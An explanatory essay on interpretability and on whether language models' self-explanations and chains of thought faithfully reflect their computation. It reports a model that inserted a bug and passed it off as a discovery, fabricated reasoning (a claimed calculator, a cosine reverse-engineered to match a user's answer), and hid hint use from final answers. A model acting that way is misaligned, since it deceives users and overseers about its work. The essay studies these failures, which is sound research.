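# Using Language Models to Explain What They Have Learned

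## What a language model knows and what explaining it would require

A language model is a computer program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. By adding a word and repeating the estimate, it can write an essay or answer a question. Its developers train it on large amounts of text rather than writing the rules it follows. The strategies it learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us", as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

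Interpretability, the field that tries to explain systems such as language models in terms people can understand, has mostly used external tools to measure and alter what happens inside them. But a language model can write fluent prose, so it could also be asked directly what it has learned. Its answer is a self-report, a statement by a model about its own knowledge, behaviour or internal state. How far anyone should believe a self-report depends on what happens inside the model between the question and the answer, and describing that requires some technical concepts.

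### One word, step by step

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completed the sentence with "Austin".

To produce its answer, the model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It replaces each token with a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between token positions (so that the position after "is" can use information from "Dallas"), and a further step that works on each position separately. Both steps compute with the weights, the numbers that store everything the model has learned. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer outputs at one position. It depends on the prompt,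 unlike the weights, which are fixed. At the end, the model turns the last activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and here "Austin" was the most probable.

A language model learns facts such as the capital of Texas through training, without anyone entering them by hand. Developers run the model over a vast body of text, compare its prediction at each position with the word that follows, and adjust the weights to make that word slightly more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as questions with good answers. Training an adapter is a variant that takes fewer computing resources, because developers freeze the original weights and train only a small set of added ones (the most common kind is LoRA). Training an adapter on documents in which Texas had moved its capital to Houston would probably make the model answer "Houston"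 instead of "Austin", and removing the adapter would bring "Austin" back.

If the researchers had asked for reasoning first, the model would have written something like "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin". This written reasoning is called a chain of thought. It includes the intermediate step, Texas, and each word becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next word. When the model answers in one word, any intermediate step has to happen in the activations.

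Activations are hard to interpret directly because a single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. To address this, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a very large dictionary. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes one with 34 million units, of which only about 100 are active at a time. Many of these directions, or features, correspond to something recognisable. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the training does not require this, and people or models name the features afterwards by looking at the texts that activate each one most strongly.

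Lindsey and colleagues used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder and found features for Texas active between the input "Dallas" and the output "Austin". When they suppressed these features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model had taken the intermediate step without writing it down, although the researchers also found a shortcut that bypassed this step. Their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it relies on a replacement model that approximates the original.

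### Facts, dispositions and concepts

"Knowledge" covers at least three things here, and they differ in how readily they turn into sentences.

A fact, such as the capital of Texas, is the easiest case, because the training text usually contains a sentence that states it. But the model may not store the fact the way a person would. Chalmers describes experiments on the model GPT-J in which researchers found the middle layers that mattered most for placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and retrained them to produce "Rome". The altered model then told people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But the change did not carry over when the phrasing was reversed, and the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not produce "the Eiffel Tower".

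The rules and dispositions that govern a model's behaviour need not have been stated anywhere in its training text. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) distinguishes several ways for a machine to have a rule. An expert system has it explicitly, as a database entry that the program looks up. In the weakest sense, a system merely conforms to a rule. An image classifier that tells cats from dogs conforms to both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat", and its answers on ordinary pictures do not show which it uses. Tacit knowledge, a notion from the philosopher Martin Davies, falls between these two. The rule is not stated in the system, but it describes an internal structure that causes the behaviour, so one can predict what altering the structure will do. Davies denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge. Budding argues that language models can, on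 evidence she calls preliminary. Whether "knowledge" is the right word remains in dispute, partly because a speaker can follow a rule of grammar tacitly and lack the concepts to formulate it. This gap between following a rule and being able to state it can make it hard to learn a model's rules by asking the model. A model that has picked up from stereotyped text that doctors are male has a rule its developers would want to know about, but it may have nothing resembling a statement of that rule.

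Concepts are the categories a model uses to sort the world. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), gives examples ranging from words that start with "anti-" to the names of capital cities. In the best-known case, researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. The same project labelled another feature "sycophancy" because it is active when the model flatters the user. Chalmers objects that this looks more like a character trait than a concept. A system can be sycophantic without having a concept of sycophancy, and it would then have no category under which to report its behavior.

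### From a concept to a proposition

A feature label is a word or phrase, which on its own is neither true nor false. Chalmers bases his case for what he calls propositional interpretability on this point. A proposition is what a whole sentence expresses, for example, that the Golden Gate Bridge is large. A propositional attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it or giving it a probability. A list of active concepts gives neither the proposition nor the attitude. If *kill* and *humans* are active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition is still not enough, because a system that represents banks as often refusing loans to some group might believe that this happens or have it as a goal.

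Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. In his chess example, the system has the goal of winning, judges with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and then makes it. A fuller log would add the reasons that link one entry to the next. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's weights hold standing attitudes, such as a belief about the capital of France that is not in current use, while its activations hold the attitudes that are. If so, explaining what a model has learned means bringing a belief from the weights into the activations and then expressing it in a sentence.

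Existing tools cover parts of that route. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier on activations, to detect whether a given proposition holds, but they have to think of the proposition first. Sparse autoencoders find things nobody anticipated, but these are mostly concepts rather than propositions. A chain of thought is already in whole sentences, which Chalmers considers an advantage, but he notes that it often misdescribes the process and leaves much out. He answers the objection that programs have no beliefs to log by using a weaker notion, under which a thermostat represents the temperature and has a target temperature whether or not it has a mind. This weaker notion is enough for explaining what a model has learned.

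No ordinary chess engine could write the log in Chalmers's example. Engines such as Stockfish play at a superhuman level, but they output only moves and evaluations. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) says that engines have largely solved the problem of finding strong moves but not that of explaining them. According to *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024), language models write fluent chess commentary but are prone to inventing things because they are poor at choosing moves. Some researchers therefore try to combine strong play and explanation in one system. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) presents QUEEN, which picks a move and explains it in words.

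Such coupling is unnecessary for most of what a language model knows, because the same weights hold both the fact about Texas and the English needed to state it. But having both knowledge and language doesn't guarantee that the two are connected. Human experts have both too, yet Michael Polanyi remarked that "we can know more than we can tell", which *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) applies to skilled professionals.

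### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose someone asks the model why it answered "Austin", and it replies that Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two standards for judging such a reply. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the answer.

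Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented system to show that an explanation can help people without being faithful to the model. The system highlights the words a model supposedly relied on, but it picks random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who see the highlights will do better at their task because the more sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who reads a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful account of how the model reached it.

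Faithfulness also comes in degrees. The swap from Austin to Sacramento supports the reply about Texas, but the reply omits the shortcut that Lindsey and colleagues found. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for grading faithfulness on a scale because explanations simplify. Any explanation will deviate from the real process for some inputs, so a strict pass-or-fail test would reject every method.

Feldhus and Kopf report that explanations written by language models are more plausible than those from other methods, but are not guaranteed to be faithful. The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness also applies to statements about a model's state, such as "I'm uncertain", and not only to accounts of its reasoning. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) reports that a change in framing could shift such statements while the model's functional state stayed fixed.

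### Five conditions for a true self-explanation

A model can produce a true statement about itself by luck, or by repeating claims about models in general from its training text. Five conditions must hold for a self-explanation to be true because of what this particular model has learned, and for a listener to be able to rely on it.

**Whether a model recalls a fact it has stored can depend on the question.** Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the original passage up to the missing name, and as known if the model also answered four questions about it, two of them in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet without written or hidden reasoning such frontier models failed to recall 25–33%. A model may name the Boardwalk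 club when asked where the band Oasis played its first gig, but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there. The standard is demanding, since failing one of the four questions counts as a failure of recall. Still, letting the models reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, so they had stored much of the knowledge that seemed to be missing. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports a more extreme gap. On average, for 7.2% of questions, a model ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate but never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

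**The resulting state must be available to whatever produces the report.** A self-explanation is a separate computation that runs after the answer, and *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) stresses that nothing guarantees it uses the state behind that answer. Any system that knows some geography could infer the step through Texas from the words "Dallas" and "Austin" in the text. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes the stronger claim that language models lack access to the processes behind their outputs. The architecture alone does not establish this, because attention can carry information forward from the positions where the model computed its answer. Whether the explanation draws on that information is an empirical question, and *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) frames the test as whether the model's claims about itself arise because they are true.

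Early evidence on whether models can describe their general behaviour is discouraging. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer under pressure, and compared the predictions with measured rates. The correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Showing the models the exact test items raised it to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. On some tests, behaviour hardly varied from model to model, so there was little self-knowledge to find. On others, nearly all the measurable variation was specific to the model, yet the self-reports still did not predict it. At least for predictions of this kind, these results count against privileged access, the ability to learn something about oneself that an outside observer with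 the same evidence could not.

**Explaining what a model knows requires words for it.** Chalmers allows that some of a system's propositions may have no expression in human language, or in the system's own, and that a log might need new notation to capture them even imperfectly. Budding makes a related point that everyday concepts may fail to describe a structure that guides a model's behaviour, even when a technical vocabulary could describe it. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports a real case, in which researchers used example positions to teach four grandmasters some of the concepts of the chess program AlphaZero.

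**Training must favour truthful explanations.** Next-word training rewards likely text, which is often but not always true. Chalmers notes that later fine-tuning does reward true answers, though imperfectly. Rewarding faithful explanations is harder, because the trainer needs to know what produced the model's answer, and Jacovi and Goldberg observe that nobody can supply labels for this. A trainer who instead rewards what sounds right will get explanations that are plausible but not necessarily faithful. Models' descriptions of themselves are also slanted in their own favour. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, models put their own rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those of a generic AI agent.

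**A listener must be able to check the explanation.** Careful reading is not enough because, as Jacovi and Goldberg remark, people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness by eye would not need the explanation. In chess, a program can verify claims about which piece attacks which, but *Hallucinations on the Board* acknowledges that computation cannot fully settle claims about plans and positional ideas. Šekrst and Geld consider the Dallas experiment the best standard available. The explanation said that a state of the network stood for Texas, so the researchers replaced that state and looked at the answer. If the explanation had been wrong, it would have predicted "Sacramento" and the model would have answered something else. This kind of test is independent of the explanation's wording, but it takes a great deal of human effort for each prompt, and the features the researchers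 manipulate belong to the replacement model. Other tests of faithfulness take less effort, but they rest on differing assumptions, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), their conclusions can vary by task and model.

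## Why reasoning in words makes language models plausible explainers

Several facts about how a language model learns and computes suggest that its self-reports could be informative. Set out as an argument, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A language model acquired its concepts by learning to predict words, so words should exist for many of them.
2. On a long problem, its intermediate results have to pass through words that it writes down.
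3. The weights that store its knowledge also produce its sentences.
4. It can discuss almost any subject, and its own knowledge is one more subject.

So a language model should be able to tell people what it has learned.

The claim about long problems is the most secure because it follows from the architecture. A model passes each position through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much reasoning it can do before producing a word. A short calculation can fit within those layers. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and found 21, then 42, then the answer 49 in successively later layers. When a calculation needs more steps than the layers allow, the model has to write an intermediate result into the text and continue from there. A reader then sees part of the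 work, although the written steps can misdescribe what the activations were doing.

The same weights store a language model's knowledge and produce its sentences, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the model can explain what it has learned. As with Polanyi's experts, who know more than they can tell, the knowledge may not be available to the processes that produce the sentences.

The claim about concepts is partly true at best. Training a model to predict words rewards it for tracking anything that helps, including things no writer mentions. For example, in text with fixed-width lines, the next token may be a line break, so a model predicts better if it keeps count of the characters in the current line. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much of a model's inner activity corresponds to words, and researchers have approached this by translating activations into words.

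### Translating an activation into words

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If the model identified the animal as a spider, an intermediate activation should carry that information.

The model's last step offers a way to read its activations. The model multiplies the final activation by the unembedding matrix, a table of numbers with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. In the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the multiplication turns an activation of 1,600 numbers into 50,257 scores, one for each token.

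The logit lens, a technique from 2020, applies this last step early. A researcher takes the activation from a middle layer, skips the later layers, multiplies by the unembedding matrix and sorts the tokens by score. This can work because each layer adds its output to the running activation instead of replacing it, so middle layers tend to use roughly the same coordinates as the last one. In GPT-2, the top-ranked tokens are often nonsense or words of the right part of speech at first, then settle on the final prediction well before the last layer.

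In other models the coordinates match less well. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it seemed to work, its output was hard to interpret, because different layers may represent the same feature differently. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a separate translation for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. This training makes it good at predicting the next word but of little use for finding the intermediate steps, because it skips to the final answer.

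The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced, gets its translation from cause and effect. Suppose someone nudges one number in a middle-layer activation. The numbers in the final layer will shift a little in response, both at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of all these responses, with an entry for the effect of each middle-layer number on each final-layer number. The researchers computed it for a thousand passages of 128 tokens and averaged the results into one table per layer. If h is a middle-layer activation, z the final-layer activation and W the unembedding matrix, then

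J = average of ∂z/∂h over positions and passages

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where "norm" is the rescaling that the model itself applies before its last step. The logit lens is the special case in which J changes nothing.

In a single passage, an activation's effect on the output combines a general tendency to say a word with uses specific to that passage. In the sentence about webs, for example, an activation that stands for "spider" pushes the model towards "8". Averaging over many unrelated passages should mostly cancel out such specific uses, leaving a general tendency to say "spider" if the occasion arises. This gives one direction in activation space for every token in the vocabulary. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, to a first approximation, a small push in the averaged direction still raises that token's score fastest across the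 contexts in the average.

To answer one question, the model had to identify the planet Mars as an intermediate step. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but showed fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in earlier ones. The tuned lens showed "red" from about a third of the way through the network. Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps. The J-lens recovered the steps best on all six, sometimes by a small margin. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word, which they take as a sign that it serves a different purpose.

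### The J-space

A list of words might still be a by-product that plays no part in producing the answer. To test this, the researchers altered the activations while the model was running. In the example about webs, they measured how far the activation extended along the "spider" and "ant" directions, swapped the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant.

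The "spider" direction could have contained a trace of "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer without going through the animal. But swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model used the concept before it computed the number. On 50 similar prompts, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

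A model can also use one direction for several purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. This gives some support to the premise about shared weights, since different computations were using the same representation. For countries, 42 of 48 swaps succeeded, but none did for number words. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or the directions for number words don't capture the representation it uses.

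The J-space is the set of activations one can build by adding together a small number of these word directions, each in a positive amount. The number must be small because a vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so with enough words one could build almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues usually allow up to 25, because about that many directions were typically active at once. Meaningful words appeared only in a band of layers from about a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end. Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space a "global workspace", a term from a neuroscientific theory about which information in the brain is available for report and reasoning. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

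Most of the model's activity lies outside the J-space. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations, and it made up only 6–7% of the model's recorded representations of particular concepts. Much of the rest seems to be bookkeeping, such as a feature for the variable in a countdown loop and another for the first digit of a page range in a citation.

Much of the model's reasoning nevertheless depends on this small part. For one set of 90 prompts, the researchers built representations of the unspoken concepts without using the J-lens, then split each into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part, which was far larger, did so in 28%, and this fell to 6% when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. These results are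 probably the best reply to the suspicion that a lens built from words will find words in anything it is applied to. The way the lens is built guarantees that its directions are connected to speech, but not that the model also uses them in silent reasoning.

Suppressing the most active word directions had a similarly selective effect. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text or pick an answer out of a passage, but with the heaviest suppression its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Its accuracy on mathematical word problems fell far less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This fits the premise about long problems, since the model doesn't have to keep a result in its activations once it has written it down.

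In one experiment, training Haiku 4.5 on what it would say if asked to reflect also changed how it behaved when it wasn't asked. The researchers interrupted the model partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to reply with ethical principles that applied to the situation. They then tested it without interruptions. In one test, the model had to summarize its progress after a transcript in which an agent had invented a software bug and planted it in the code. After training, its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" had become more active in its J-space, and removing the directions for these words brought the score back to 0.22. On a second benchmark, about deceptive instructions, removing them undid only part of the improvement.

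Anthropic's researchers obtained these results on Anthropic's models. They have released their code, and others have since applied the lens to other developers' models.

### What one-word readings miss

One such study, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026), addresses an obvious weakness of the J-lens, which has directions only for single tokens. Gong, Huang and Wang gave Llama-3.1-8B a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model should infer "black hole" before it reaches "event horizon". The J-lens ranked "black" eighth, but "black" could equally be the start of "black coffee". Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" would not solve the problem, because the sum would be the same for "hole black".

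Gurnee and colleagues proposed a partial solution, the template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that the word would naturally complete, then averaged the activations at the point where the word was due. This gave them a direction for each word. When they swapped the direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, the model changed its answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". But the method can find only concepts that are on the word list.

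The Concept Lens of Gong and colleagues makes a new list of phrases for each activation. It takes first tokens such as "black" from an existing lens and has the model complete them into phrases that suit the prompt. It then inserts each phrase into a fixed text, which contains an instruction to remember the concept followed by a sentence about Paris being the capital of France. The method derives a direction for each phrase from the model's activations during that unrelated sentence, and ranks the phrases by how well their directions match the original activation. The ranking matters because the model sees the prompt when it proposes phrases, so it could just be guessing well from the text.

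Across 2,400 prompts and five models, the Concept Lens ranked the right phrase among its top ten readings 36.6% of the time when it used the J-lens for clues, and 54.5% when it used the R-lens, another one-token method. The template lens did so 21.7% of the time. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten in 80–99% of cases, depending on the model and lens. So the method usually ranked the right phrase highly when it was among the candidates, but often didn't generate it.

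Phrases can also reveal things that single words would hide. The model answered "Noor is the youngest" to two logic puzzles, one of which contained a contradiction. The Concept Lens returned "contradiction between the statements" for one puzzle and "youngest person" for the other.

Even a good list of phrases supplies concepts but doesn't state propositions, which is the gap that concerned Chalmers. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model may organize its concepts in ways their lens cannot detect. Turning the list into a sentence still requires an interpreter, and the model is an obvious candidate.

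### The model as a partner

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue for having the model explain itself. They call most interpretability research inspective, meaning that people open up the network and examine it. In agentic interpretability, the model takes the initiative in explaining itself to a person through conversation. It works out what the person knows and where they are confused, and adapts its explanation to help them understand the model better.

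They compare the model to a good teacher. A model that has no information about its listener must guess what to explain or explain everything at length, which may work for simple ideas but not for difficult ones. In one of their imagined examples, a version of AlphaZero that can talk might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It might then introduce a concept that people have no word for, set puzzles that use it and answer questions along the way.

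The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment, but it addresses several objections. A conversation leaves no fixed result for other researchers to examine, so Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end. Evaluation is harder because the person's replies are part of the method. Two people may end up with quite different explanations, which makes results difficult to reproduce. Other language models could stand in for the person in some tests, and researchers could measure practical outcomes, such as whether a developer finds faults faster. Kim and colleagues also concede that conversation is an inefficient way to get a complete account of a model.

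The method's greatest difficulty is that it needs a cooperative model. In 2025 its proponents judged that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and saw a chance to learn from them before that changed. Some cases in the J-space paper make that judgment look optimistic. During tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in a codebase, decided to insert one and presented it as a discovery. The J-lens showed "panic" at the point where the model changed course and "fake" as it wrote of adding the bug, before its text contained any word suggesting deception.

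For models that might deceive, Kim and colleagues recommend inspective methods, but they also propose "open-model surgery", which combines inspection with conversation. Researchers would alter the model's internal state during the conversation and ask it to explain what had changed, much as surgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could see. The swaps in the J-space are a simple version of these alterations, but nobody has shown that a model can keep explaining what has changed.

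A cooperative model can still be a bad teacher of this subject, because its explanations may be plausible without being faithful.

### The missing premise

The conclusion could be false even if all four premises are true, because none of them is about what causes a particular report. The argument also needs the premise that what the report describes helped cause it.

There is good evidence that some simple reports seem to depend on the model's internal state. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and it said "Soccer". When they swapped "soccer" for "rugby" in its activations, it said "Rugby". In a larger test of such swaps, they used separate representations of the concepts. Swapping the part inside the J-space brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. But the model was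 naming a word it had just selected, which is a much smaller task than explaining what it has learned.

A report can also depend on one internal state while the behavior it describes depends on another. The same researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked which language the passage was in, the model's answer changed to French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, its output was still fluent Spanish. In another test, they replaced line-length counts in the forties with counts in the sixties. This changed a model's reported line length from 46 characters to 65, but it did not move the line breaks when the task was to continue the text. Without the swaps, both reports would have been correct,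 and nobody could have told from the words alone that the behavior had a different source.

General knowledge can interfere even when researchers insert the relevant activation directly into a prompt and ask the model to describe it. Gong and colleagues cite evidence that familiar word associations can override what the activation contains, so the model produces a plausible description of something else.

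Suppose someone asks a model whether it makes more mistakes in long multiplication when it answers at once than when it writes out the steps. The model answers yes, and tests confirm this. But people have written a great deal about this weakness of language models, and the model could be repeating what they wrote without drawing on anything about itself. To check, researchers could fine-tune it on multiplication problems and their answers, without any text about its abilities, until it no longer had the weakness. If it still reported the weakness, its earlier answer probably did not depend on how well it could multiply.

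## How far written reasoning matches the computation behind it

Whether a chain of thought accurately records how a model reached its answer depends largely on whether the model needed to write it. It therefore helps to know which problems a model can solve without writing out any reasoning.

### What has to pass through text

A model with L layers can carry out at most about L steps before it writes a word, if each step needs the previous result. A longer prompt doesn't lengthen this chain, because attention can read from other positions but only from lower layers. In an ordinary model, a result can get from the top layer back to the bottom only through written text. Each word the model writes gives it another pass through the layers, so after n words the chain can have up to (n + 1) × L steps.

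Whether a model has to write out intermediate results depends on how many steps must happen in sequence, not on the total amount of work. Checking whether any of 500 numbers is negative takes a lot of work, but a model can check them all at the same time. Applying a rule to a number, then to the result, and so on 500 times takes 500 consecutive steps. Unless there is a shortcut, a model with fewer than 500 layers has to write down some of the results.

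A model can make quite complicated judgments in one forward pass. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain to Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked which other symptom to check for. It answered "visual disturbances". Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active before the word had appeared in the text. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, a symptom of the other illness whose features had been active. The model then correctly gave preeclampsia as its reason for the original answer, although it could also have worked that out afterwards from the symptoms.

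The computation within a pass also doesn't take place in any particular language. In *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, Perrigo describes how the same researchers asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three cases, along with others that determined the language of the answer. So the premise that a model reasons in words can be true only of the steps it writes down.

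### Adding 36 and 59

The best-known mismatch between a model's method and its explanation of that method comes from simple addition. Lindsey and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 through the model and recorded when each feature was active. Some features responded to the rough size of the numbers and others to their last digits.

To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. On one, features for the approximate size of each number lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95. The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorized table, and neither path carries a one.

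The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. This is partly right, since the model does use the fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. But the model got the tens digit from an estimate of the total, not by carrying.

The two methods have different origins. Training adjusted the weights until the model was good at predicting the digits after an equals sign, and this produced the parallel paths. The training text contains no description of those paths, but it does contain many people's explanations of how they add, nearly all of which use the method taught in school. The model learns from this text to give that explanation when someone asks, and nothing in this training compares the explanation with the computation. Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model produced its answer, not its explanation,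 so this account of where the explanation comes from is an inference, but it is hard to think of a better one.

Other models also add using methods that aren't taught in school. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that circles as it moves forward, and proposed that the models add by manipulating these helices. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition module in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers.

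The model described carrying the one after it had given its answer, so the description wasn't a chain of thought. If the model had written out the school method first, the same description could have been accurate, because the model would have predicted each digit from text that included the digits it had already written. Even then, the description would not have explained how the model got 15 from 6 and 9.

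### One faithful chain of thought and two unfaithful ones

Writing the reasoning before the answer does not guarantee that it is accurate either. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out its steps. In one, it needed the square root of 0.64, and the tracing showed that it computed the square root of 64. In the other two, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly. In one of these, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation.

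In the third case, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8, so that the multiplication would produce the user's answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to arrive at the new one. In the square-root problem, a wrong suggestion made the model second-guess itself somewhat, but it still reached the correct result.

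The third chain of thought is unfaithful because it presents 0.8 as the result of a calculation from the angle, which it was not. The 0.8 did lead to the final answer, as the text implied. The researchers picked these examples by hand and already suspected what they would find. Their method also cannot explain why the model attended to the user's suggestion.

### Hint experiments

Tracing a single prompt takes hours, so most evidence about faithfulness comes from quicker experiments that need only the model's outputs. Researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

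Turpin and colleagues (2023) established the approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 several worked multiple-choice examples, with the options reordered so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on new questions and to justify the choice by reasoning about the question's content. Across 13 tasks, such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. One of the 426 explanations that supported a biased answer mentioned the bias.

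Those models had no special training in reasoning. Developers later used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, to produce reasoning models that write long chains of thought before replying. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two of them with six kinds of hint, including a remark attributed to a professor and an answer left in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Further reinforcement learning on correct answers raised the rate at first, but it levelled off well below 100%.

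Newer results look better, but they depend heavily on the scoring method. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an overall acknowledgement rate of 69.7% when a Claude Sonnet model judged the chains of thought, and 82.6% when a combination of keyword rules and another model did. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. The rise from 25% or 39% is therefore not a reliable measure of progress, especially since the models were different too. In all the model families, models acknowledged hints that involved social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule.

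In the same experiments, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought but in none of its final answers, which are the part a user sees. These figures are rough because they come from keyword matching, and a model can mention a hint without stating that it relied on the hint. Still, a person who reads only the final answer would miss information that the model wrote in its chain of thought.

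### When the model cannot do without the text

Using a hint such as "the answer is C" takes very little computation. The hint can influence the answer within a single forward pass, so the chain of thought can be about something else. The hint experiments therefore test written reasoning in cases where it is least necessary for reaching the answer.

Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, replied in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by repeating the hint experiments with clues that took several steps to decipher. When a clue was too complicated to use without writing out the steps, the models' chains of thought almost always showed them working on it.

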